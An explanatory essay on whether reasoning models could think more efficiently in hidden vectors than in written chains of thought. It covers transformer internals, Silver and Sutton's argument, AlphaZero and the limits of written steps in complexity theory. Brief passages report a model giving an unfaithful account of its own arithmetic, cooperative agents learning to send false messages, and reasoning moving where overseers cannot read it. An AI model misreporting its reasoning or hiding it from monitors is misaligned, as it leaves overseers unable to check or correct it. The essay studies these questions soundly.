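# Could AI systems learn to reason more efficiently without human language?

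## How a language model reasons in words

Large language models are programs that continue text. The ones that do best at mathematics, programming and science are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before answering a hard problem. Researchers call these steps the chain of thought. They are mostly ordinary language, with some mathematics and code, because the models learned to write from human text. The steps help the model get hard problems right and let people read how it arrived at an answer. Some researchers expect human language to be a poor medium for machine reasoning, and a growing number of experiments move some or all of the steps into the numbers inside the network, where nobody can read them directly. The possible benefits and drawbacks of this change depend on how current models work.

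### One sum, one forward pass

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on problems like 42 + 20 − 15. The first thing the model wrote counted as its answer, so it couldn't write out intermediate steps. It got 93.2% of the problems right.

Software first cuts the text of the problem into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Llama-3 has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the input is 42, a plus sign, 20, a minus sign, 15, an equals sign, and some spaces. A look-up table then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recent reasoning model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers in the smaller version and 7,168 in the larger.

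The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and the two DeepSeek models have 43 and 61, and each model uses the same number for easy and hard problems. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one next token. The vector for one token position at a given layer is called a hidden state. In each layer, attention first brings in information from other positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, so each hidden state accumulates the results of successive layers.

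Attention is a kind of soft look-up. From its hidden state, each position computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the last position, the layer multiplies that position's query q with the key k of every position so far, its own included, and turns the products into weights that add up to one:

weight of position s = exp(q · k_s / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. The position then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the query at the equals sign matches the key at 42 well, most of that sum comes from the value at 42. A position receives nothing from the positions after it.

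Mamidanna and colleagues tested how a model's layers compute a sum such as 42 + 20 − 15 by disabling parts of the network. In nearly the first half of the layers, they replaced each hidden state with its average over many other problems that had the same token in that position, so the state at 42 held no information about the 20 or the 15. In the next two layers, they let the last position receive information from all the others. After that, they cut nearly all the remaining links between positions. The network still solved 94.4% of the A + B − C problems that the full model had solved. The numbers move to the last position over a few layers near the middle of the network, and the later layers do the arithmetic there. The model need not compute 42 + 20 first, store 62 at the position of the 20, and then subtract 15, as a person might.

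Yan (2026) found something similar in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, using sums of two numbers up to 999. Yan copied the model's hidden state at the last position from one problem into another. Copying it in the early layers had no effect, but from about the middle layer onward, the model gave the first problem's answer to the second problem every time.

At the top of the stack, one more matrix turns the last position's hidden state into a score z for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities:

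p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The number τ is the temperature. When it is near zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which is how Yan read off his answers. At 1, the software picks a token at random using the model's own probabilities. Picking one token from the list is called sampling in both cases, and for this problem the token should be 47.

The software then appends 47 to the text, and the new token becomes the input of the next forward pass. The keys and values of all earlier positions are still in memory, in the key-value cache, so the model only has to process the new position, with attention using the stored keys and values. The cache grows with every token and takes up a lot of memory in long chains of thought. Much of the engineering in *DeepSeek-V4* goes into compressing it. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs a tenth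 of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. DeepSeek also keeps caches on disk so that a new request with the same opening text can reuse them.

### Why writing adds sequential work

Llama-3-8B can also write out the steps, as in "42 + 20 = 62, 62 − 15 = 47". Not counting spaces, that takes eleven tokens and therefore eleven forward passes, each using the token written by the one before. The longest sequence of layers that must run one after another grows from 32 to 352. Most of that computation goes to copying symbols, and the extra layers are unnecessary for this sum, though longer problems require them.

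The cache is a limited memory because each layer can read only what the layer below it produced at earlier positions. If the number 62 first forms in layer 30, only layers 31 and 32 can use it at later positions through the cache. Once the model has written the token 62, the number enters again at the bottom, and all 32 layers can use it for the subtraction. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory because, in a standard transformer (the network design described above), it is the only path from later layers back to earlier ones.

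More input does not help either. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer text makes the computation wider but never deeper, whereas writing T tokens sends the information through T passes in sequence. They tested this on a task with no known shortcut. The model reads a list of instructions for rearranging five cards, each drawn from a set of 60 possible rearrangements, and has to name the single rearrangement equivalent to the whole list. Small four-layer transformers that learned to write down the running result after each instruction solved lists of every length tried, from 8 to 128. When the experimenters erased the written results before the answer, accuracy fell to one in sixty, no better than guessing. Models that had never learned to write steps solved short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones, and adding layers only changed the length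 at which this happened.

The evidence from ordinary mathematics is harder to interpret. He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on two sets of competition-style problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. But nobody knows how many of those problems a single pass could solve in principle, so the drop may include some that a different model could have answered at once. More generally, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) prove that intermediate tokens widen the class of problems a transformer of fixed depth can solve. The exact limits depend on assumptions about precision and on unproved conjectures in complexity theory.

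### Where the written steps come from

A model first learns to write in pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the network's internal numbers (its parameters) so that, at every point in the text, it gives the true next token a higher probability based on the text so far. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far). The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens for the smaller V4 model and 33 trillion for the larger, from web pages, mathematics, code, scientific papers and other long documents. Human text contains many worked solutions, and a model that predicts such text well can also produce it. Before there were reasoning models, users could improve answers by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Pretraining also leaves the model with what Korbak and colleagues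 call a natural-language prior, which means it tends to use words in its reasoning steps much as people do, although nothing in the architecture requires this.

Outcome reinforcement learning then trains a model that can already write reasoning steps to get better results by writing many of them. It rewards the final result and does not grade the steps. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually simple version, in which a model named R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, at temperature 1. A simple program checked the final answers, and the model earned a second reward for following the required format, with its reasoning between two markers. The training method then scored each attempt relative to the group with the formula A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the attempt's reward. If 4 of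 the 16 attempts are correct and all have the right format, each correct one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token of the better attempts more likely and every token of the worse ones less likely, whether or not the step it belongs to was useful. Over the run, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model wrote longer responses without being told to, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its reasoning also became harder to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

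Most developers add further steps to this basic method. For the released R1 model, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. For V4, it trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, and taught a single model to imitate them all. It also set different penalties on length, which is why users can choose between three levels of reasoning effort. The core idea has still spread widely. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1, Kimi 1.5 and Qwen3 alongside R1 as systems that rely on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers.

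### Reasoning that is written and reasoning that is not

Most of the computation in any transformer does not happen in words. A forward pass consists of arithmetic on hidden states, which can include whole steps of inference. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates an internal representation of Texas, which leads to Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the unwritten step affects the result. According to *ADAG* (2026), later work found very similar stages in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

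The chain of thought, by contrast, consists of tokens. In the running example it is the string "42 + 20 = 62, 62 − 15 = 47", and anyone with access to the output can read it. Users of commercial systems often see something other than the raw chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw chain of thought from the summary that a provider may show in its place, and both from the explanation that accompanies the final answer. A summary can leave out hesitation and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more orderly than it was.

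Latent reasoning means intermediate steps that a model carries out in hidden states without writing them as text. In practice, the term refers to designs that add sequential work which would otherwise need tokens, so it doesn't cover the Dallas example. The border is a little fuzzy, since a 61-layer model has more room for unwritten steps than a 32-layer one. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the large and varied literature on such designs. One family feeds a hidden state back to the model as its next input in place of a token. Given 42 + 20 − 15, such a model might pass along a vector that encodes 62, or something no person would think of, and write only the 47. Another family runs the same layers several times before each token. These methods can replace the written chain or only shorten it, so a model with latent reasoning may still write a good deal. Reasoning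 in a form that people cannot reliably understand is informally called "neuralese", a term that *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains for a general audience.

When a model writes out its reasoning, three properties of the text matter for oversight. Legibility is how well a person can understand the reasoning, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) judges it by whether a typical reader without tools can follow the text. Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects what caused the answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer, human or machine, can use the text to predict or detect behaviour of interest.

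A text can have one of these properties and lack another. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1. This explanation is legible, but it doesn't match the two parallel computations the researchers had found inside the network, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable only for a given class of monitors, and only if those monitors detect it more accurately than a simple baseline on cases held back for the test.

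## The case that machines could learn better ways to think

A reasoning model writes its steps in words because it learned from human text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that machines could learn better ways to think. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Sutton is a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Most of their essay is about data. They expect AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and less and less from human writing. The argument about thinking takes up only a few paragraphs.

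### From a universal computer to a better one

Silver and Sutton begin by conceding that a model can act as a universal computer by appending tokens to its own context. A universal computer can run any algorithm if it has enough time and memory. The context serves as the memory, as endless paper would for a person working through an algorithm by hand.

Universal systems can still differ greatly in efficiency. A clerk who counts in tally marks can do all the arithmetic that a clerk with decimal digits can, but needs a million strokes for a number that the other writes in seven digits. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best universal computer available, and say that more efficient mechanisms of thought "surely exist". They offer no proof or measurement. Their intuition is plausible because language developed among people talking to one another, and it would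 be a coincidence if it also suited a network with thousands of numbers at every position. But almost nothing that engineers use is the best possible, and the argument doesn't show whether the gain would be two percent or a thousandfold.

Proposed alternatives to human language include non-human languages that use symbolic, distributed, continuous or differentiable computations. A symbolic computation manipulates distinct symbols by exact rules, as algebra, computer code and formal proofs do. In a distributed computation, many numbers together represent a piece of information, such as the value 62, and each of those numbers also helps represent other things. A continuous computation works with quantities that can change by any amount, however small. For example, a vector can lie partway between two entries in the fixed list from which a model must pick each token it writes.

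A computation is differentiable if calculus can show how a tiny change at any step would alter the result. Suppose a network working on 42 + 20 − 15 passes along a number h as its version of 42 + 20, then subtracts 15, and training penalises the squared distance from the right answer:

penalty = (h − 15 − 47)² = (h − 62)²

At h = 60, the slope of the penalty is 2 × (60 − 62) = −4, so the training software raises h. If the model had instead written the token 60 and answered 45, a reward based on the final answer would have shown only that the attempt failed, not where.

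A representation can have several of these properties at once. A transformer's hidden states are already distributed, continuous and differentiable, while a formal proof is symbolic and has none of the other three.

The last step in the argument is that an AI system can in principle discover or improve such methods by learning how to think from experience. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then produced a hundred million more through trial and error with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton say it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can learn how to think from experience, but weaker evidence that it can develop a new medium for thought,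 because people designed the formal language in which it writes its proofs.

Silver and Sutton also worry that a system trained to imitate human thought will inherit human mistakes. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by running experiments and revising their ideas. This is a strong argument for letting machines test their beliefs against the world, but it has little bearing on language, since physicists wrote down both Newton's mechanics and its successors in words and mathematics.

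### Three claims that can come apart

The essay claims that better media for thought exist and that learning can find them. It also warns that AI systems may become harder to interpret as they move away from human modes of thinking. In discussions of "neuralese", this warning often becomes the stronger claim that people could not read the new medium at all. Each of these claims needs to be tested separately.

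Experimenters could test whether a better medium than text exists by training two systems of the same size on the same data, letting one reason in text and the other in the alternative medium, and comparing how much computation each needs per correct answer. Token counts alone would be misleading, because a method that writes fewer tokens may do more arithmetic for each one. A clear win for the alternative across a broad range of problems would show that a better medium exists, but a failure would be much weaker evidence against one, since someone might still come up with a better design.

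We would have evidence that learning can find a new medium for reasoning if a system started without the medium, was rewarded only for its results, and came to use it anyway. A medium that engineers design and install doesn't provide that evidence. The resources used in training also matter, because a long search could use up whatever the new medium saves.

Whether people could read the medium depends on the people and their tools. To test this, researchers would give people the system's intermediate states and the best available translation, then ask them to predict its behaviour in cases they had not seen. If they predicted no better than people who saw only the problem, the medium would be unreadable for that purpose, at least for now.

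Whether a medium makes reasoning more efficient and whether people can read it are separate questions. Decimal notation works better than Roman numerals for long multiplication, and people read it without trouble. A network could also develop a code that nobody can read and that is no faster than English.

### What AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is probably the best precedent for a machine that discovers its own knowledge. It learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes in a position as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore promising continuations and improve the move probabilities. Training then adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the improved probabilities and the actual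 result of the game. As the network improves, so does the search, which then provides better targets for further training.

AlphaZero learned what to look for in a position, but engineers wrote the search procedure it used to think ahead, and that procedure stayed the same throughout.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined the network at successive stages of a million training steps. They fitted a weighted sum of the numbers z in one layer, w · z + b, to predict a human chess concept such as king safety, then tested it on positions not used in the fit. Such sums predicted many human concepts with high though imperfect accuracy, often from around step 32,000 onwards. The relative values that AlphaZero placed on the pieces also moved close to those in chess books. A good prediction only shows that the information is present in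 a layer, and the network may not use it in the way a person would.

AlphaZero reached this knowledge by a different route from human players. Nearly all recorded games from 1400 to 1800 open with the king's pawn moving two squares forward, and players added other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Training runs also differed. In one famous opening, two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a similar probability to a different reply that many experts consider just as good. Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted from the network's later layers remained unexplained.

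Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for knowledge that human games lack. They represented a chess concept as a direction v in the network's internal space. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines that its search had also considered, and looked for the simplest direction that separated them:

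minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for each move t

Here z⁺_t holds the network's internal numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻_t holds the same for the weaker line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, pushes most entries to zero.

This gave far too many candidates, some familiar and others specific to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether each concept could help an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it. They trained the weaker version on example positions and tested it on new ones. Requiring that it not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games could account for better than grandmasters' games could, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

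Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried puzzles built around three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51, and all four improved. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

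One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White, though it looks like a waste of time, because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. That makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

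The results suggest that people can learn at least some of what a machine discovers without human help. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it was very small. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The concepts had also passed a test of teachability, so the results are little evidence about the ones that failed it. The grandmasters learned from moves on a board, which they and AlphaZero already shared, and not from AlphaZero's vectors. Schut and colleagues point out that a truly new concept might need a new word, and that their verbal descriptions may miss some of a concept's depth.

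### From a board to the world

Chess suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate millions of games without error. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so nobody has to judge whether a plan was sensible. Silver and Sutton concede that agents trained this way mastered Go, poker, StarCraft II and many other games, but that their success did not carry over to open-ended problems, where the goals are many and hard to define. Mathematics with a proof checker and programming with good tests share some of the advantages of a game, while business decisions and medical treatments have few of them.

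Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurable events in the world. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, a tutor from exam results, and a materials scientist from the strength of a sample. The agent would also learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and use it to plan. AlphaZero uses the rules of chess in the same way, but a learned model would contain errors that the agent would have to correct as it went. This experience is also slow to collect. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials take time however clever the designer is, and they say this might slow runaway progress.

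Silver is now trying to build such systems. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in the company, describes the company's goal as agents that discover new knowledge for themselves, beyond the limits of human-generated data. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it had hired people from Google DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture firm Flying Fish. These announcements cover the company's staff, funding and aims, so the experimental case still rests on earlier systems such as AlphaZero and AlphaProof.

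According to rustj's summary in *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that large language models are fundamentally limited by their dependence on human data, and that the next major advance will come from systems that learn through action, trial and error, and simulated experience. Physics World reports that he also showed an audience in Heidelberg a sped-up home video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down again, to illustrate a different way a system might learn.

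Silver's recent statements are mostly about where knowledge comes from, which is a separate matter from the medium in which a system thinks. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to check its work from rewards for correct answers while still writing in words. A model can also learn everything it knows from human text and reason in hidden states. So Silver could be right that machines need to learn from experience even if text remains a good medium for their reasoning.

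### Codes that agents invent

Communication between artificial agents offers a more direct test, because these agents do invent their medium. In *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), two agents share a reward and send each other a vector of 64 numbers at each step. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning. The channel is differentiable, so training can adjust the sender's message according to how it affected the receiver. In one game, two cars have to cross an intersection without colliding, and neither can see the other. They might report their exact positions at every step, or announce only when they enter and leave the intersection, and an observer can't tell which from the numbers. Andreas and colleagues called this kind of language "neuralese". The word is now also used for the reasoning inside a single model.

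There are no bilingual speakers of neuralese and English, so Andreas and colleagues had to define translation in another way. They treated two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. By Bayes' rule, a listener who sees x_b and receives the message z should believe in a situation x_a to the degree

p(x_a | z, x_b) ∝ p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b)

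The first factor is how often a speaker in situation x_a would send z, and the second is how common that combination of situations is. The translator computes the beliefs that result from the agent's vector and from each phrase that people used in the same game, then picks the phrase that leads to beliefs closest, on average, to those from the vector.

An example shows why the translator was designed to match beliefs and not actions. Suppose a language can describe shapes only as having "few" or "many" sides, and a listener must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. The speaker means a hexagon, which in this game is large. "Many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but the listener pulls the right lever only after the false message "few". A translator trained purely for cooperation would therefore learn to send false messages. Matching beliefs reduces performance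 only slightly, at least in idealised games. If the average difference in beliefs, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most D and rewards run from 0 to 1, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward.

Translation worked well for simple messages. In a game about naming colours, a simulated human listener did slightly better with translated neuralese than with people's own descriptions, which suggests that the agents had found a more effective way to describe colours. Translation was much harder in the driving game, where a listener had to choose which of two situations a message came from, so guessing would be right half the time. Agents using their own code were right 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the human baseline in ordinary language. The simulated human listener, given translated neuralese, was right only 57% of the time.

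This comes closer than chess to showing that AI systems can learn a medium of their own, although the agents used it to communicate, not to think through a problem. It also shows that "unreadable" is a matter of degree. Andreas and colleagues could work out what a vector meant because they knew the small world it described. Their dictionary contained only phrases people had already used in the game, so at best it could match a new idea to the nearest human expression. Artificial agents can avoid this problem by learning each other's codes. *Learning Translations* (2024) trained newcomers to cooperate with established communities of agents, then tried the same methods on recordings of people steering both cars.

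### Thinking without words, and what words add

People also do a good deal of thinking without language. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed the evidence in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. The brain areas that process language respond little when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or work out what someone else is thinking. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still do these things.

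This counts against the view that all reasoning needs words, but it is weak evidence about which medium would be more efficient for a machine. Most of the patients had used language for decades before they lost it, and may have learned arithmetic and logic with its help. The brain also has specialised systems that evolved long before language, whereas a language model learned most of its abilities from text. Language models already carry out some reasoning steps within a forward pass, without writing them down, but it is unclear whether doing more of them that way would be more efficient.

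Language has considerable advantages as a medium. It is compositional, so speakers can combine familiar words to describe a situation nobody has met before. It also carries concepts that took centuries to refine. A model that has learned terms like "derivative" and "natural selection" can use a great deal of earlier thought with a few tokens. A self-taught system would have to find its own equivalents.

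Text also includes mathematical notation and program code, which are symbolic languages of the kind that Silver and Sutton recommend, and reasoning models already write both. A model can write a program, run it and read the result in a few tokens, even if the program performed a billion operations. Written symbols also stay exact, so a 62 is still 62 a thousand steps later, whereas small errors in a vector can build up as the network passes it along.

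Results from the past decade also support the use of language. Silver and Sutton themselves say that human text gave agents a wide range of abilities, while training in simulated worlds had brought narrower successes. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, treats the building of large neural networks as one of the most expensive scientific experiments in history and draws a lesson from it about how useful language is for thinking. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at Google DeepMind, still believe that language models can go a long way.

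Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019 holds that researchers keep building their own intuitions into machines and keep losing to general methods that learn with massive computing power. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes it as one of the most influential essays in current AI research. The lesson predicts that learned ways of thinking will beat hand-designed ones. On one reading, this means that learning will eventually discard reasoning in human words. But nobody programmed language models with rules of reasoning. They also learned by a general method at great scale, from data that contained human language. The lesson is therefore compatible with a system that keeps human language and gradually adapts it. Silver and Sutton leave room for such a mixture, since they suggest that an agent could use a language model's reasoning to choose actions within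 a plan or to simulate their consequences.

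## The limits of reasoning through tokens: bandwidth and depth

A model can continue a computation beyond one forward pass by writing out its steps, but it can only send information back to its first layer as tokens. Bandwidth is the amount of information that can get from the end of one pass to the start of the next. Depth is the number of operations that can follow one another, each using the result of the one before. Arguments against language as a medium for machine reasoning often appeal to both limits at once, but the two should be considered separately because increasing one doesn't increase the other.

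### Seventeen bits per token

A choice among V equally likely options carries log₂ V bits of information. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that gives

log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

At this rate, a model would need nearly 3,900 tokens to spell out one hidden state. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that this mismatch is a reason to change the design. A standard model computes a vector at the top layer, uses it to pick one token, then discards it. If later steps need information from that vector that the token doesn't convey, the model must either use more tokens to express it or compute it again.

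Both figures are upper limits. A token to which the model assigns probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 90% carries only about 0.15 bits. Much of ordinary prose consists of such predictable tokens.

The figure for the hidden state overstates what a model can use by even more. Many of the 65,536 bits record differences too small to affect any later layer. The network also computes the state from the text so far and its fixed parameters, so the state can't contain more information about the problem than the text does. For "42 + 20 − 15 =", which is six tokens if we ignore the spaces, that is at most about 100 bits. A wide channel can still save work, because the vector may hold results that took dozens of layers to compute, and a model that can pass them on doesn't have to derive them again.

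A standard model also keeps information beyond the token in its key-value cache, which holds far more than 17 bits per step. However, only layers above the one that produced a result can use it at later positions. Wang and colleagues call these stored states "depth-frozen" and point out that the top layer's output never enters the cache. This restriction lets developers train on all positions of a text in parallel, but it has no benefit during generation, when the model produces one token at a time anyway.

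Feeding the top vector back along with the token would remove this restriction, but it would not make the computation meaningfully longer. Wang and colleagues note that running T tokens through L layers gives about T × L layers in sequence, with or without the extra vector.

### What a single pass can compute

To describe the limits of a single pass, theorists compare it with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates (AND, OR and NOT) that turns a string of zeros and ones into an answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the answer. Since a longer input makes a forward pass wider but never deeper, one pass behaves like a circuit of constant depth. The relevant classes of problems, from smallest to largest, are:

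- **AC⁰**: problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, where each gate may read any number of inputs and the number of gates grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- **TC⁰**: the same, with additional gates that output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count.
- **NC¹**: problems for polynomial-size circuits whose gates read at most two inputs, and whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.
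- **L**: problems that a computer can solve with a working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.
- **P**: problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Each class contains the ones above it. TC⁰ is provably larger than AC⁰. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved this, or even that P is larger than TC⁰.

Which problems a model can solve in a single pass depends on how precisely it stores numbers. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, a pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves a tighter limit for models that use a fixed number of digits and round after every addition, as real ones do. A single pass of such a model can solve only problems in AC⁰, so on long enough strings it can't tell whether the number of ones is odd. That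 limit doesn't rest on any conjecture. By contrast, tracking the order of five shuffled cards is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so it is beyond a single pass with growing precision only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which is unproven.

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't establish what a particular model can do with a particular problem. He and colleagues measured this on their card task, using small models that were given the correct running result at every position during training but could not write it down at test time. A model with two layers kept track of about 8 instructions, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. A model with 61 layers might therefore do a good deal of sequential work in one pass, if it had learned how during training.

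### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal compare a transformer that writes t tokens with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that performs one simple operation at a time. Let n be the length of the input, TIME(t) the problems such a machine can solve in t operations, and CoT(t) the problems that some transformer can solve with t written tokens. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors,

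TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

So t tokens are enough to imitate t operations of the machine, and the machine can imitate the transformer in roughly t² + n² operations. The power of a transformer then depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input:

| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | At most problems in L |
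| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Every task that needs only a fixed number of memory states, such as tracking the five cards |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

A transformer can, for example, work out whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another if it takes about n² steps. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which log n steps would help. One reason is that so few tokens can form only a limited number of chains. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are 1,024 chains of ten tokens, and a wide, shallow circuit could check them all at once and keep the consistent one. This argument relies on low bandwidth, so it would not rule out a benefit from ten steps that each passed on a whole hidden state, since there would be far too many possible chains to check.

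The proof in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* shows how written steps add depth. It constructs a transformer that evaluates a circuit one gate at a time. Suppose the circuit applies NOT to input A, then AND to the result and input B. If A is 0 and B is 1, the model attends to A, computes NOT 0 and writes 1. In the next pass, it attends to B and the 1 it just wrote, computes the AND and writes 1. Because each written value becomes input to later passes, a circuit with T gates takes T tokens, however deep it is.

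The two proofs make different assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal describe one transformer that works for inputs of every length, but they modify its normalisation step, use a slightly unusual rule for which positions it may read, and idealise its attention so that it averages equally over the positions it selects. The gate-by-gate construction uses numbers of fixed precision, but it stores the circuit's wiring in the position encodings (the vectors that mark each token's place in the text) and may need a different model for each input length. Both proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but neither shows that training will find them.

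In the accompanying experiments, small transformers did learn such solutions. One group trained on written intermediate results and had to produce them at test time. A second group received the same results as training targets at the input positions but could not write them out. The first group did much better at combining rearrangements, repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder, and evaluating circuits, especially when the models had few layers. Shallow models in the second group could also add numbers and keep the remainder, a task that parallelises well, for inputs of moderate length.

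Training can also fail to find solutions that exist. He and colleagues tried another set of 60 operations that a single pass can handle in theory, but without written steps their four-layer models still got only a quarter of the long lists right. In another test with the five cards, models that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, did no better than chance. The depth limit can't explain this, since four layers were enough for about 30 instructions in the earlier test.

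These theorems greatly weaken the argument that text should be replaced because it limits which problems a model can solve. A transformer that writes enough tokens can solve everything in P, and a system that reasons in vectors can't get beyond P in a polynomial number of steps either, because an ordinary computer could simulate it. The case for another medium therefore has to rest on efficiency, which could still improve a lot. A million forward passes for an input of a thousand tokens counts as "polynomial", but Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

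The theorems also hold for any symbols, English or not, that carry the right information from one pass to the next. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which hold the state of a computation between passes, from reasoning text, which is that sequence as a person reads it.

### Dots in place of steps

If tokens helped only by giving the model more passes, their content wouldn't matter. Researchers test this by putting filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites tests in which two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

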